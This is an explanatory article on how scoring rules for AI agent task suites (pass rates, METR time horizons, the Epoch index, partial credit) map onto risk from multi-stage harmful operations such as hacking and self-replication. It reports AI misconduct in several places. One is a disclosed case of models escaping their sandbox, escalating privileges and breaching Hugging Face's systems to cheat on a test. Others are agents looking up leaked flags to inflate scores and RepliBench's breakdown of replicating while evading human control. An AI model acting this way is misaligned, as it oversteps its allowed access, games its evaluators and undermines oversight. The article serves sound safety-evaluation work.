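# How scores on AI agent task suites relate to real-world risk

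## What a task suite measures and what a claim about risk needs

An agent evaluation tests what a language model can do when it has tools and can act on its own. AI companies and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) run these tests before a model is released. Some measure skills that a person could use to cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or growing pathogens. Because each test covers one narrow problem, evaluators group many of them into a task suite and report the results together, often as a single number.

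Developers cite low scores to argue that their models are too weak to be dangerous, and critics cite high scores to argue the opposite. Both use how often a model solves separate problems to infer how likely it is to complete a whole harmful operation, and then what would happen outside the test. How sound this inference is depends partly on how the evaluator combined many results into one score. Different methods can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

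### Agents, runs and suites

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes some text, which usually ends in a request to use a tool such as a command line. Software around the model carries out the request and feeds the result back, and the model writes again. Evaluators call this software the scaffold or harness. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of an agent tests the harness and the model together. The loop can run for anywhere from a handful of tool calls to thousands of steps, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

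A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. An agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, so evaluators repeat each task to see how often the agent succeeds. AISI did this on a private suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained hacking puzzles that an agent solves by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. The full write-up, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, reports on 6,390 runs, with nine models each attempting every task ten times. The agents worked inside a sealed-off Linux machine with five tools: one for running Python code, one for running shell commands, two for taking compiled programs apart, and one for submitting flags. They could submit wrong flags without penalty. A run ended when the agent submitted the right flag, filled the model's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), or used 2.5 million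 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write.

That suite is fairly uniform, yet its tasks ranged from novice to expert level. Other suites are more mixed. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* uses a suite that combines five benchmarks, with tasks ranging from terminal commands that take a person under a minute to puzzles that take hours. The puzzles require very different skills, including cryptography, attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

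Grading varies as well. Some tasks are graded only on whether the agent submits the right flag. Others, according to Anthropic's guide, may be graded by software tests, a check on the final state of the environment, a second language model with a rubric, or a human expert. An evaluator can also require every check on a task to pass, or can add up weighted checks and set a threshold, so a "pass" may be much stricter on one task than on another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks of agents' safety and finds that rule-based scoring is the most common method, used in 28 of them. It also reports that 34 run in a sandbox, an environment cut off from real systems, and that the choice of benchmark can reverse which model ranks higher.

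A score also depends on elicitation, which is the effort, tools and computing power an evaluator uses to get a model's best performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques. Evaluators write prompts that push the model to break a problem down, give it more tools, generate several answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI points to research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. In safety work, the more serious mistake is to do too little elicitation, because someone outside the laboratory may try harder than the evaluator did. The right amount also depends on which attacker the evaluator has in mind. A well-funded criminal group would get different results from the same model than a lone amateur would, and AISI varies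 its elicitation to imitate attackers with different resources.

### Average pass rates

The simplest way to summarize an agent's results on a task suite is to report how often it succeeded. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (October 2025) says the institute most often reports an average pass rate, the fraction of attempts across a set of tasks that an agent got right. The institute argues that this number is useful but also lists what it can hide.

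A pass rate shows how often an agent fails but not why, so a refusal or a mistake in using a tool looks the same as a lack of skill. Two agents with similar rates may differ in ways that matter for safety, for instance if one misreports its progress or takes disruptive actions. The rate also doesn't show how much better the model would do with more elicitation, and bugs in the test can lower it.

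The refusal problem was severe in the hacking study, where one of the nine models did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its runs. In those transcripts, which ran to about 800 messages each, 95% of what the model wrote was some form of apology for being unable to comply, usually typed into the tool for submitting flags. A grader that checks only for the right flag scores these runs as failures. AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model was able to solve tasks it had never attempted, which seems right. This uncertainty matters more for a claim about danger than for most other uses of the score, because a refusal is evidence about the model's training, and an attacker who gets around it can use whatever skill the model has.

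Errors can make a score too high or too low. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which agents looked up the flags in online blog posts, which inflates a score. They also collected a case of a scoring bug in HCAST, a suite of software tasks, that understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

The term "pass rate" can mean different things, even in two accounts of the same study. In AISI's short post, it is the share of attempts that succeed. In the longer write-up, it is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in k runs, known as pass@k. The write-up's headline figure, that the newest model from each of two developers solved 55% of the tasks, is a pass@k result with ten runs per task. An agent that solves every task in one run out of ten would score about 10% by the first definition and 100% by the second.

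AISI's list doesn't include how an agent's successes are distributed across skills. An agent with a pass rate of 55% might be mediocre at everything, or it might be excellent at attacking websites and very poor at cryptography. This difference may not matter much for tracking progress from one model to the next, but it matters a great deal for a claim about a harmful operation, because the agent would need all of the particular skills that the operation requires.

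### Dangerous chains and why suites test them in pieces

A chain is a sequence of stages that must all succeed for a harmful outcome to occur. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a real example. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had found a way out of their isolated environment. They exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gave themselves higher privileges, moved from system to system, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they took answers that helped them cheat on the test. A model that could do all of this except escape the isolated environment would not have reached Hugging Face's systems.

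Such chains can be long. *Introducing SOLVE+*, by Irregular, a company that tests what models can do in cyberattacks, notes that a full operation can take an expert weeks or months, and that each step is a focused problem of its own. Evaluators can therefore write tasks for individual steps. AISI's *RepliBench* does this for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself across the internet. It works backwards from that outcome to four things an agent would need to do: get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), obtain money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and stay there without coming back under human control. These four are divided into 20 families of tasks and 86 individual tasks. All of the tasks test components of replication, and none has an agent carry out the whole process.

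An end-to-end test, in which the agent must complete every stage itself, would answer the question more directly. There are several obstacles to running one, and the law is the most rigid. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a realistic study of whether AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons could violate national security laws or the treaties that ban those weapons. Publishing the results might itself be harmful. Researchers instead use harmless stand-ins, such as culturing low-risk bacteria or synthesising a pharmaceutical, and the full studies remain rare and expensive.

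The legal problem is smaller in hacking, since evaluators can build a network and attack it, but realistic tests are still expensive. A realistic network has people defending it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the RAND research institute, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) judge that tests with active defenders are much more complex and expensive to build, and that their results depend on how good the defenders are. They also think such tests are now necessary, because simpler ones are no longer hard enough for agents. On safety grounds, CSIS argues that after the recent escapes evaluators should not even try to reproduce military systems or advanced laboratories perfectly, since an agent could do more damage with what it learns or reaches in a more realistic test.

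Most suites test separate parts of a workflow. Bengio and colleagues observe that in biological and chemical testing, evaluators generally assess tools one at a time, although a real workflow might combine several AI systems. They add that it is unclear whether the results overstate or understate the risk.

### From score to risk

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out in full the reasoning that connects a task suite to a verdict on danger, using hacking as its example. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable; the nuclear and aviation industries have used them for years. In this template, the developer argues from inability, meaning that the model could not do the harm even with every safeguard removed. The developer starts with a risk model, which names an attacker, a method and a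 target, and derives proxy tasks from it, such as a suite of capture-the-flag puzzles for the skill of finding vulnerabilities. The developer then tests the model on those tasks and reasons from the results to the overall claim that the risk is acceptable.

The argument depends on a step that Goemans and colleagues call substitution. The developer wants to claim that a model is bad at finding vulnerabilities, but has evidence only that it fails a suite of vulnerability-finding tasks. The evidence can stand in for the claim if the suite and the test conditions represent the real world, and the template requires the developer to state that assumption as a separate claim that needs its own support. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes the same step as converting "something measured" into "something useful".

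When a harm requires a chain of stages, converting a suite score into a risk estimate takes two steps. The first is to estimate the whole-chain success rate, which is the share of runs in which an agent completes every stage under test conditions. The second is to estimate risk from that rate, which requires facts that no suite contains about who would use the model, what they would target and what defences they would face.

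The two inferences fail for different reasons. Going from a suite score to a whole-chain success rate is partly arithmetic, and researchers can check whether a scoring rule predicted the whole wherever they have measured both the parts and the whole. They can't check the inference from the whole-chain rate to real harm unless the harm occurs. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general difficulty that results before a model's release often fail to predict its behaviour afterwards.

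Suite scores are still useful. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, holds that a score is valid only for a particular interpretation and use. AISI's tracking of hacking skill is a suitable use. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports a February estimate that the length of task models could complete in its narrow cyber suite had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate from the previous November was eight months, and two newer models later beat both trends. A suite of separate tasks can support a claim like this about the speed of progress, but a claim that a given model could, or could not, carry out an attack from start to finish needs more evidence.

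AISI concludes from RepliBench that a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, which is useful evidence for an inability argument. It does not claim that a model that can do all of them could replicate. Testing each part separately does not show whether a model can put the parts together, and agents have often failed at that. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on single tasks and then fail when they must put them in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular adds that single-task tests therefore underestimate operational risk, which is odd, because a test that hides failures ought to overestimate it. The weakness is no longer universal, since the company's account of SOLVE+ describes a recent swarm of agents that sustained an intrusion from beginning to end over several days.

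### Whether strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another

Statisticians faced the problem of combining unlike measurements into one number long before there were AI agents to test. Governments and international bodies do this when they publish indices that rank countries on competitiveness or sustainable development. The standard manual for building such indices is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's research centre.

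The handbook sorts methods by whether they let a country offset a deficit in one dimension with a surplus in another. An ordinary weighted average allows this. According to the handbook, the weights in such an average work as exchange rates, setting how much of one thing makes up for a shortage of another, although people tend to read them as statements of importance. With equal weights, a country that loses ten points on schooling and gains ten on exports keeps the same score. Sometimes that is acceptable. But if the analyst believes that no amount of economic growth can make up for a loss in social cohesion, an average is the wrong tool, and the handbook recommends a method that does not allow the trade.

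An agent score is compensating if strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another, and non-compensating if it cannot. The fraction of tasks solved is compensating, since each solved task adds the same amount whichever skill it tests. Partial credit for completed steps is usually compensating too. A weakest-link score, which takes the lowest score among the skills a chain requires, is non-compensating because improving any other skill leaves it unchanged. Critical-path scoring, which multiplies the success rates of the stages, falls somewhere between. Pass@k concerns how many tries an agent gets, and averaging it over tasks gives a compensating score.

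Doing better at one stage of a chain can offset doing worse at another, but only up to a point. If an agent's success rate halves at one stage and doubles at another, it completes the whole chain as often as before. Because no stage's success rate can exceed 100%, the agent's success rate on the whole chain can never be higher than its rate on its weakest stage.

### Two invented models

A small example lets us compare scoring rules without arguing about any real model. Suppose a task is a chain of five independent stages, meaning that an agent that reaches a stage has the same chance of passing it however the earlier ones went. Suppose also that the evaluator has measured each stage perfectly, with no refusals, bugs or leaked answers. Model A succeeds at each stage 70% of the time. Model B succeeds at four of the stages 95% of the time and at the fifth only 5% of the time.

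If the stages are independent, the success rate for the whole chain is the product of the five stage rates. For model A, that is 0.70⁵, or about 0.168. For model B, the four strong stages give 0.95⁴, or about 0.815, and the weak stage reduces this to 0.815 × 0.05, or about 0.041.

| | Four of the stages | Remaining stage | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% each | 70% | 16.8% |
| Model B | 95% each | 5% | 4.1% |

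Model A completes the chain in about 17% of runs, and model B in about 4%. The position of B's weak stage in the chain doesn't affect these figures. Even if B succeeded every time at the other four stages, it would complete the chain in only 5% of runs. But if its developer raised its success rate on the weak stage to 70%, B would complete the chain in 57% of runs, far more often than A.

Real stages are seldom independent. An intruder who sets off an alarm early will find every later stage harder, and an agent's mistakes can spread and compound over many turns, according to Anthropic's guide. Dependence can also help an agent, as when a password stolen at one stage gives access at the next. The example treats the stages as independent so that any disagreement between two scoring rules comes from the rules. On these numbers, A is about four times as likely as B to cause the harmful outcome,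 so a rule meant to track danger should score A higher, preferably by a similar margin.

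## Fraction solved and difficulty-weighted averages

The fraction solved is the average success rate over all the tasks in a suite. If a suite has N tasks and an agent succeeds in a share sᵢ of its runs at task i, then

fraction solved = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Fraction solved gives each of the N tasks the same weight, 1/N, however hard it is. The evaluator still has to choose what to average over.

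Suppose a suite has ten tasks. Nine are variants of one password-cracking puzzle, which the agent always solves. The tenth asks the agent to get from one computer into another, and it always fails. An average over tasks gives 90%. If the evaluator treats the nine variants as one family and gives that family the same weight as the tenth task, the agent scores 50%. If the evaluator runs each puzzle once and the tenth task ten times, then pools all the runs, the agent scores 9 out of 19, or 47%.

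METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI agents work on their own, suggested in 2024 that a family's total weight might grow only with the logarithm of its number of tasks. Taken literally, this gives a family of one task no weight, since log 1 = 0. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that METR now divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. This gives 75% in the invented suite.

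An average over tasks estimates how the agent would do on a task drawn at random from the suite, and an average over task families estimates how it would do on a random kind of task. The family average is the better guide for claims about a chain of skills, because an operation needs every skill in the chain, however many tasks the evaluator wrote for each.

Neither choice helps compare the two invented models. Model A's fraction solved is 70%, and Model B's is 77%, the average of four stages at 95% and one at 5%. B scores higher, although A completes the chain about four times as often.

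The average limits the whole-chain rate only loosely. If the stages are independent, an average of 77% over five stages allows a whole-chain rate of at most 0.77⁵, or 27%, which an agent reaches when it is equally good at every stage. The lowest possible rate is zero, because four stages at 96% and one at 0% also average to 77%. For an average of 70%, the range is zero to 17%. A five-stage average rules out a whole-chain rate of zero only if it is above 80%. At an average of 90%, for example, neither a single stage nor the whole chain can fall below 50%. With twenty stages, the average must be above 95% to rule out zero.

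An evaluator can also change the scores, and even which model scores higher, by adding tasks to the suite without any change to the models. If the evaluator adds five easy tasks that both models always solve, A rises to 85% and B to 88.5%, though neither becomes more likely to complete the chain. If the evaluator instead adds five tasks that test the skill B lacks, A stays at 70% while B drops to 41%.

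This also makes the fraction solved hard to use for tracking progress over years. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein says that models usually do very badly on a benchmark at first, then developers improve them until scores bunch up near the top. Researchers then move to a harder benchmark and have no common scale for comparing the old and new results.

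### METR's levels of task length

METR's 2024 protocol, an early attempt at such a scale, is an example procedure for testing whether an agent could do serious harm without people being the bottleneck. It sorts tasks by difficulty, measured by how long they take a person, before averaging. Level k holds tasks of between 4ᵏ and 4ᵏ⁺¹ minutes, so each level covers tasks four times as long as the one before. Level 0 has questions that take one to four minutes. Level 3, at one to four hours, includes making a phishing site with a plausible domain, login page and email. Level 6, at 64 to 256 hours, includes finding a weakness in a network, writing a worm to exploit it and turning the network into a botnet, a set of hijacked computers under one controller.

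The evaluator averages the runs of each task, then the tasks in each level, and adds the seven level averages to get a total, L. The horizon in hours is H = 4^L / 60. An agent that solves every task in levels 0 to 2 and none in higher levels has L = 3, so its horizon is 4³ = 64 minutes, which is where level 2 ends. For an agent whose success falls off gradually, H is the task length at which failures on shorter tasks balance successes on longer ones. The formula assumes that the agent always solves tasks under a minute and never solves tasks over 256 hours.

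METR illustrates the formula with four made-up profiles. Here are the first and the fourth:

| Time the task takes a person | Profile 1 | Profile 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 4–15 minutes | 94% | 70% |
| 15–60 minutes | 80% | 60% |
| 1–4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4–16 hours | 10% | 40% |
| 16–64 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 64–256 hours | 0% | 20% |
| Total L | 3.34 | 3.70 |
| Horizon H | 1.7 hours | 2.8 hours |

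For profile 1 the sum is 1 + 0.94 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.34, and 4^3.34 is about 103 minutes. For profile 4 the sum is 3.7, and 4^3.7 is about 169 minutes.

METR warns evaluators to assume that the total is misleading for an agent like profile 4, which does rather badly on short tasks and rather well on month-long ones. In the sum, 20 points gained on month-long tasks offset 20 points lost on tasks of under an hour. No single task length describes an agent that fails three in ten tasks of a few minutes but completes a month-long task in one attempt out of five. The 2.8-hour figure badly understates what the agent might do if the long successes are real, and is too high if they come from leaked answers or a faulty grader.

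Even a small fault of that kind could change how the profiles rank. METR's suite had only one or two tasks in its top two levels, and those levels contribute 0.5 to profile 4's total. Without that contribution, profile 4's horizon would halve to 1.4 hours, below profile 1's. The protocol therefore has evaluators check that success approaches 100% as tasks get easier, and that a few tasks don't dominate the score.

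Sorting by level solves the problem of easy tasks, because an evaluator can add a hundred more two-minute questions without changing that level's weight in the total. METR wanted this property so that it could improve the suite without resetting every safety threshold. METR says raw percentages would be enough if the tasks were spread evenly over the amount of dangerous autonomy they require.

The levels don't correct for uneven skills, though. Suppose the five stages of the invented chain each take a person one to four hours, and both models solve all tasks shorter than that and none that are longer. B still ranks first, with L = 3.77 and a horizon of 3.1 hours, compared with L = 3.70 and 2.8 hours for A.

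METR averages scores across tasks mainly to reduce noise. If evaluators took the maximum, or looked only at a few chosen tasks, one memorised task could decide the result. Averaging reduces that task's effect. METR also wanted a number that moves smoothly, so that developers could forecast it and state how far a model is from a threshold. These are good reasons to use an average as a stable measure of an agent's general level, but they don't show that it tracks the success of a chain, and METR did not claim to have shown this. The protocol lists among its limitations that nobody had verified the metric empirically and that it ignores how relevant each task is to risk.

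METR cautiously concluded from the score that an agent with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe (above 0.1%), even if the developer then scaled the model up fourfold. This conclusion applies only to weak models, and frontier models have long since passed one hour.

### Time horizons

In March 2025 METR replaced the levels with a fitted curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gives an agent six runs at each task, and fits a logistic curve, which falls from 100% to 0% in an S shape as tasks get longer:

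success rate at length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and β sets how steeply success falls. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon at any other success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). An agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours has an 80% horizon of one hour if β is 1, but only 15 minutes if β is 0.5.

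METR's profiles 1 and 4 would differ in this way. Both cross 50% success on tasks of one to four hours, so their 50% horizons would be close. But profile 1 still has an 80% success rate on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, while profile 4 has fallen to 70% on tasks of 4 to 15 minutes.

The horizon measures human working time, and agents usually finish much faster. In Rein's examples, a person takes seconds to pick out which of a few files probably holds a password. An experienced data scientist takes a few minutes to write a short script to process a spreadsheet, and a machine-learning engineer takes about eight hours to repair a neural network whose internal representations someone has scrambled.

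The horizon has an advantage over the fraction solved for judging chains. Rein hopes that length, once expertise is factored out, tracks something like the number of actions a task needs. METR also doesn't count a set of unrelated problems as one long task, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks. An eight-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes the next fault. Such a task is a small chain, and an agent that completes it has combined its steps successfully, but it doesn't test chains whose stages lie in different fields.

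At its 50% horizon, an agent mostly has some tasks it can do and others it can't, rather than an even chance at each. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The pattern is general: Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if success depended only on the model and the length of the task, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should be all successes or all failures, but in the data 83% are. A chain of tasks that includes one the agent can't do will therefore stop there nearly every time.

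In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that people overstate the precision of the time-horizon method. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Horizons also differ by field. They are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where the agent has to work from what is on the screen. An agent with a four-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of a few minutes in visual computer use, partly because models' vision is poor.

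The measurement can't capture high reliability. According to the note, METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in every length band, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty, to estimate a 99% horizon. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. High reliability matters to an attacker who needs many stages to succeed, because errors compound from one stage to the next. Even the 80% horizon is partly an artefact of the fitted curve, which has only two parameters and so can't match the results on easy and hard tasks separately. As a result, a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on very hard tasks.

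By January 2026, relatively few of the suite's tasks were too hard for the latest models, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a time-horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

Two outside analyses help show which parts of the method are reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how human time translates into difficulty for an AI.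 Difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely changes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 2024 protocol's levels have the same weakness because they count every quadrupling of length as an equal step.

The newest figures are from METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks than the old suite had, and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, based on coverage in The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6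 months.

### Composite indexes

A time horizon needs a human time for every task. A composite index does without, and can therefore take in many benchmarks at once. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Nguyen and Fithian explain that it draws on item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised school tests. The theory estimates two things together from a table of who passed what: an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

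log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Weighting results by difficulty lets an evaluator compare models that took different tests, because a good result on a hard benchmark implies more ability than the same result on an easy one. However, the resulting index score has no natural unit, so readers can interpret it only by comparing it with other scores. A layman can understand a time horizon of four hours without such a comparison.

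In an index of this kind, strength in one skill still offsets weakness in another. In a Rasch model, if all the AI models take the same tasks, each one's estimated ability depends only on how many it solved. An AI model that solves only the ten hardest tasks gets the same estimate as one that solves only the ten easiest. More elaborate versions give some tasks more weight, but they still add up successes, and model B would still rank above model A on the five stages.

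The ECI is useful for judging the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes a METR report on Anthropic that used the ECI this way and found that improvement since October 2025 was roughly twice as fast as before. The ECI is a weaker guide to whether a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from Epoch's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

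### Whether one ability drives every task

All these averages would be informative about a chain if a single general ability determined how well a model does at everything, and tasks differed only in how much of it they required. A model with a higher average would then have more of that ability, do better at every stage, and complete the chain more often. The average would rank models correctly even if the suite contained none of the chain's stages.

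Models A and B could not both fit the Rasch model. Under that model, B's drop from 95% to 5% would mean that the fifth stage is far harder than the other four, and harder by the same amount in log-odds for every model. A model that passed the four easier stages 70% of the time would pass the fifth only about 0.6% of the time and complete the chain in about 0.15% of runs. B would then be ahead on both the average and the chain, so A can beat B on the chain only because it has a skill that B lacks.

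METR relied on something like this condition in 2024. It accepted that its suite would miss a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but poor with computers, because it expected the first dangerous autonomous models to be quite general.

Decent evidence supports the condition within software work. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's original method, which gives each model its own slope β, with one that makes all models share a slope. With a shared slope, the models' curves never cross, so a model that is better at one task length is better at all of them. The shared-slope method predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. That supports a single ranking of models across task lengths, though not across kinds of task. Across fields, METR has found similar exponential trends at very different absolute task lengths, as one would expect if the same improvements in training were raising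 performance in all of them.

The large gaps between fields aren't necessarily evidence against the condition. If using a screen is hard for all current models, their horizon for screen work will be short, but one ability can still put them in the right order. Nguyen and Fithian point out that a single scale of difficulty may also still work on benchmarks where human time predicts AI success poorly, with human time being a poor measure of that difficulty. The condition fails if the order of the models changes from one kind of task to another.

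In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ran models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including cybersecurity, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they call it bad at software engineering. For a chain of steps that depends on software engineering, the model with the best overall score might therefore be the wrong one to worry about.

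Models also seem to be improving fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models of the same generation finish week-long tasks with checkable answers. The likely cause is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results and so works best where software can check them.

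Figures from inside AI companies support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which examines how the company's coding agents speed up its research, finds that their performance is uneven. The agents finish 46% of the delegated tasks that take a researcher two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A model with a 50% horizon of a working week should finish far more than 46% of three-hour tasks of the kind METR uses.

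Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts an index into hours, and part from researchers giving their agents tasks that nobody could finish, but these effects would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33.

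None of these studies tests the condition on the stages of an actual dangerous chain. Nguyen and Fithian's checklist for a valid measure includes whether two numbers, one for the model and one for the task, describe the results well enough or whether more would fit much better, but they assume that two are enough. Until someone checks, a large gap in average scores is fair evidence about an operation that consists almost entirely of software work, such as the hacking tasks to which AISI has applied the time-horizon method. It is much weaker evidence about operations such as self-replication, which requires an agent to obtain money as well as administer servers.

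## Partial credit for steps completed

Time horizons and averages over tasks both count a run as either a success or a failure. An agent that breaks into a server but can't open the last file gets the same zero as one that never finds the server. Partial credit distinguishes these agents by scoring the share of steps, checkpoints or rubric items each one completes. To use it, an evaluator has to list the steps in advance, decide how much each counts, and check after the run which ones the agent completed.

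### How evaluators calculate it

The simplest form uses a fixed list:

partial credit = steps completed / steps on the list

Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, scored agents on ten hacking challenges this way. The steps, such as identifying a service, recovering a password and gaining administrator rights, came from a published solution to each challenge. One language model summarised the log of each run, and another judged which steps the agent had completed. AISI also counts steps completed on its simulated networks.

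Evaluators differ over how a failed step should affect the rest of the score. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that operate websites, records which steps depend on which, and when one step fails, it also fails every step that depends on it. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which tests office work done through a command line, instead uses a weighted average of its checks.

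Some rubrics are trees. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper's rubric starts from one broad requirement and divides it into narrower ones until each can simply pass or fail, which gives 8,316 pass-or-fail items in all. Scores then move up the tree:

score of a requirement = Σ (weight × score of each part) / Σ weights

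Suppose a paper has a main experiment with weight 3 and a side experiment with weight 1. The main experiment is graded on three equal parts: whether the agent wrote the code, whether the code ran, and whether the results matched the paper. If the agent does everything except match the main result, it scores (3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1) / 4, or 75%, without replicating the paper's main finding.

A completion bonus can make up for some of this. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, gave agents 175 tasks in a simulated software firm and scored each as

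score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if every checkpoint passed, otherwise 0)

A run that earns 90% of the points scores 45%, and a run that earns all of them scores 100%.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, an early suite of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional competitions, also used steps as guidance. They turned each task into a series of questions, or subtasks, that ended with "What is the flag?" They reported three scores:

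- unguided performance = 1 if the agent finds the flag without the questions, otherwise 0
- subtask-guided performance = 1 if it finds the flag after working through the questions, otherwise 0
- subtask performance = questions answered correctly / questions asked

In one guided run, GPT-4o failed to identify the file that contained a vulnerability but answered the other four questions correctly, including the last, and scored 4/5. The question after the one it missed named the file, so the score partly measures how well an agent does after it receives information it failed to find.

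### Early warning

Evaluators use partial credit mainly because it can show progress before any run succeeds. In preliminary tests by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, no agent captured the final flag in any of the ten challenges, so pass-or-fail scoring would have given every model zero. They then scored ten inexpensive models by steps completed, and the results ranged from 5% to 35%.

Partial credit can show that an agent has improved even when it still rarely completes a whole task. Suppose a task has five independent stages, and a run ends at the first failure. If an agent's success rate at each stage rises from 30% to 50%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.2% to 3.1%. An evaluator who runs the improved agent ten times still has a 73% chance of seeing no successes. Partial credit, measured as the average share of stages completed, rises from 9% to 19%. This change is much easier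 to detect because every run contributes to the average.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends including milestones in tests of dangerous capabilities, for roughly this reason. Developers can't run such tests constantly, so they set a safety buffer, a result that triggers action some way before the model becomes dangerous. They can't set that buffer if the score stays at zero until the model has the dangerous capability.

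How much warning partial credit gives depends on how hard the remaining steps are. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes ExploitBench, which uses 41 real bugs in V8, a JavaScript engine. The benchmark has five levels, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. Most public models could crash the engine, and four could gain some control of its memory, but none escaped the sandbox that contains it. Mythos Preview, a model available only for research, reached the last level on 18 of the 41 bugs. The levels showed where public models were stuck, but not how soon a model would get past that point.

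Tracking completed steps also helps explain why an agent failed. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) looks at hacking agents that have to reuse something they obtained earlier in a task. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at this, but in most of its failures it had never obtained anything to reuse. This distinction matters to a safety evaluator because fixing an early fault could reveal that the model already has the later skill.

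### What the score assumes

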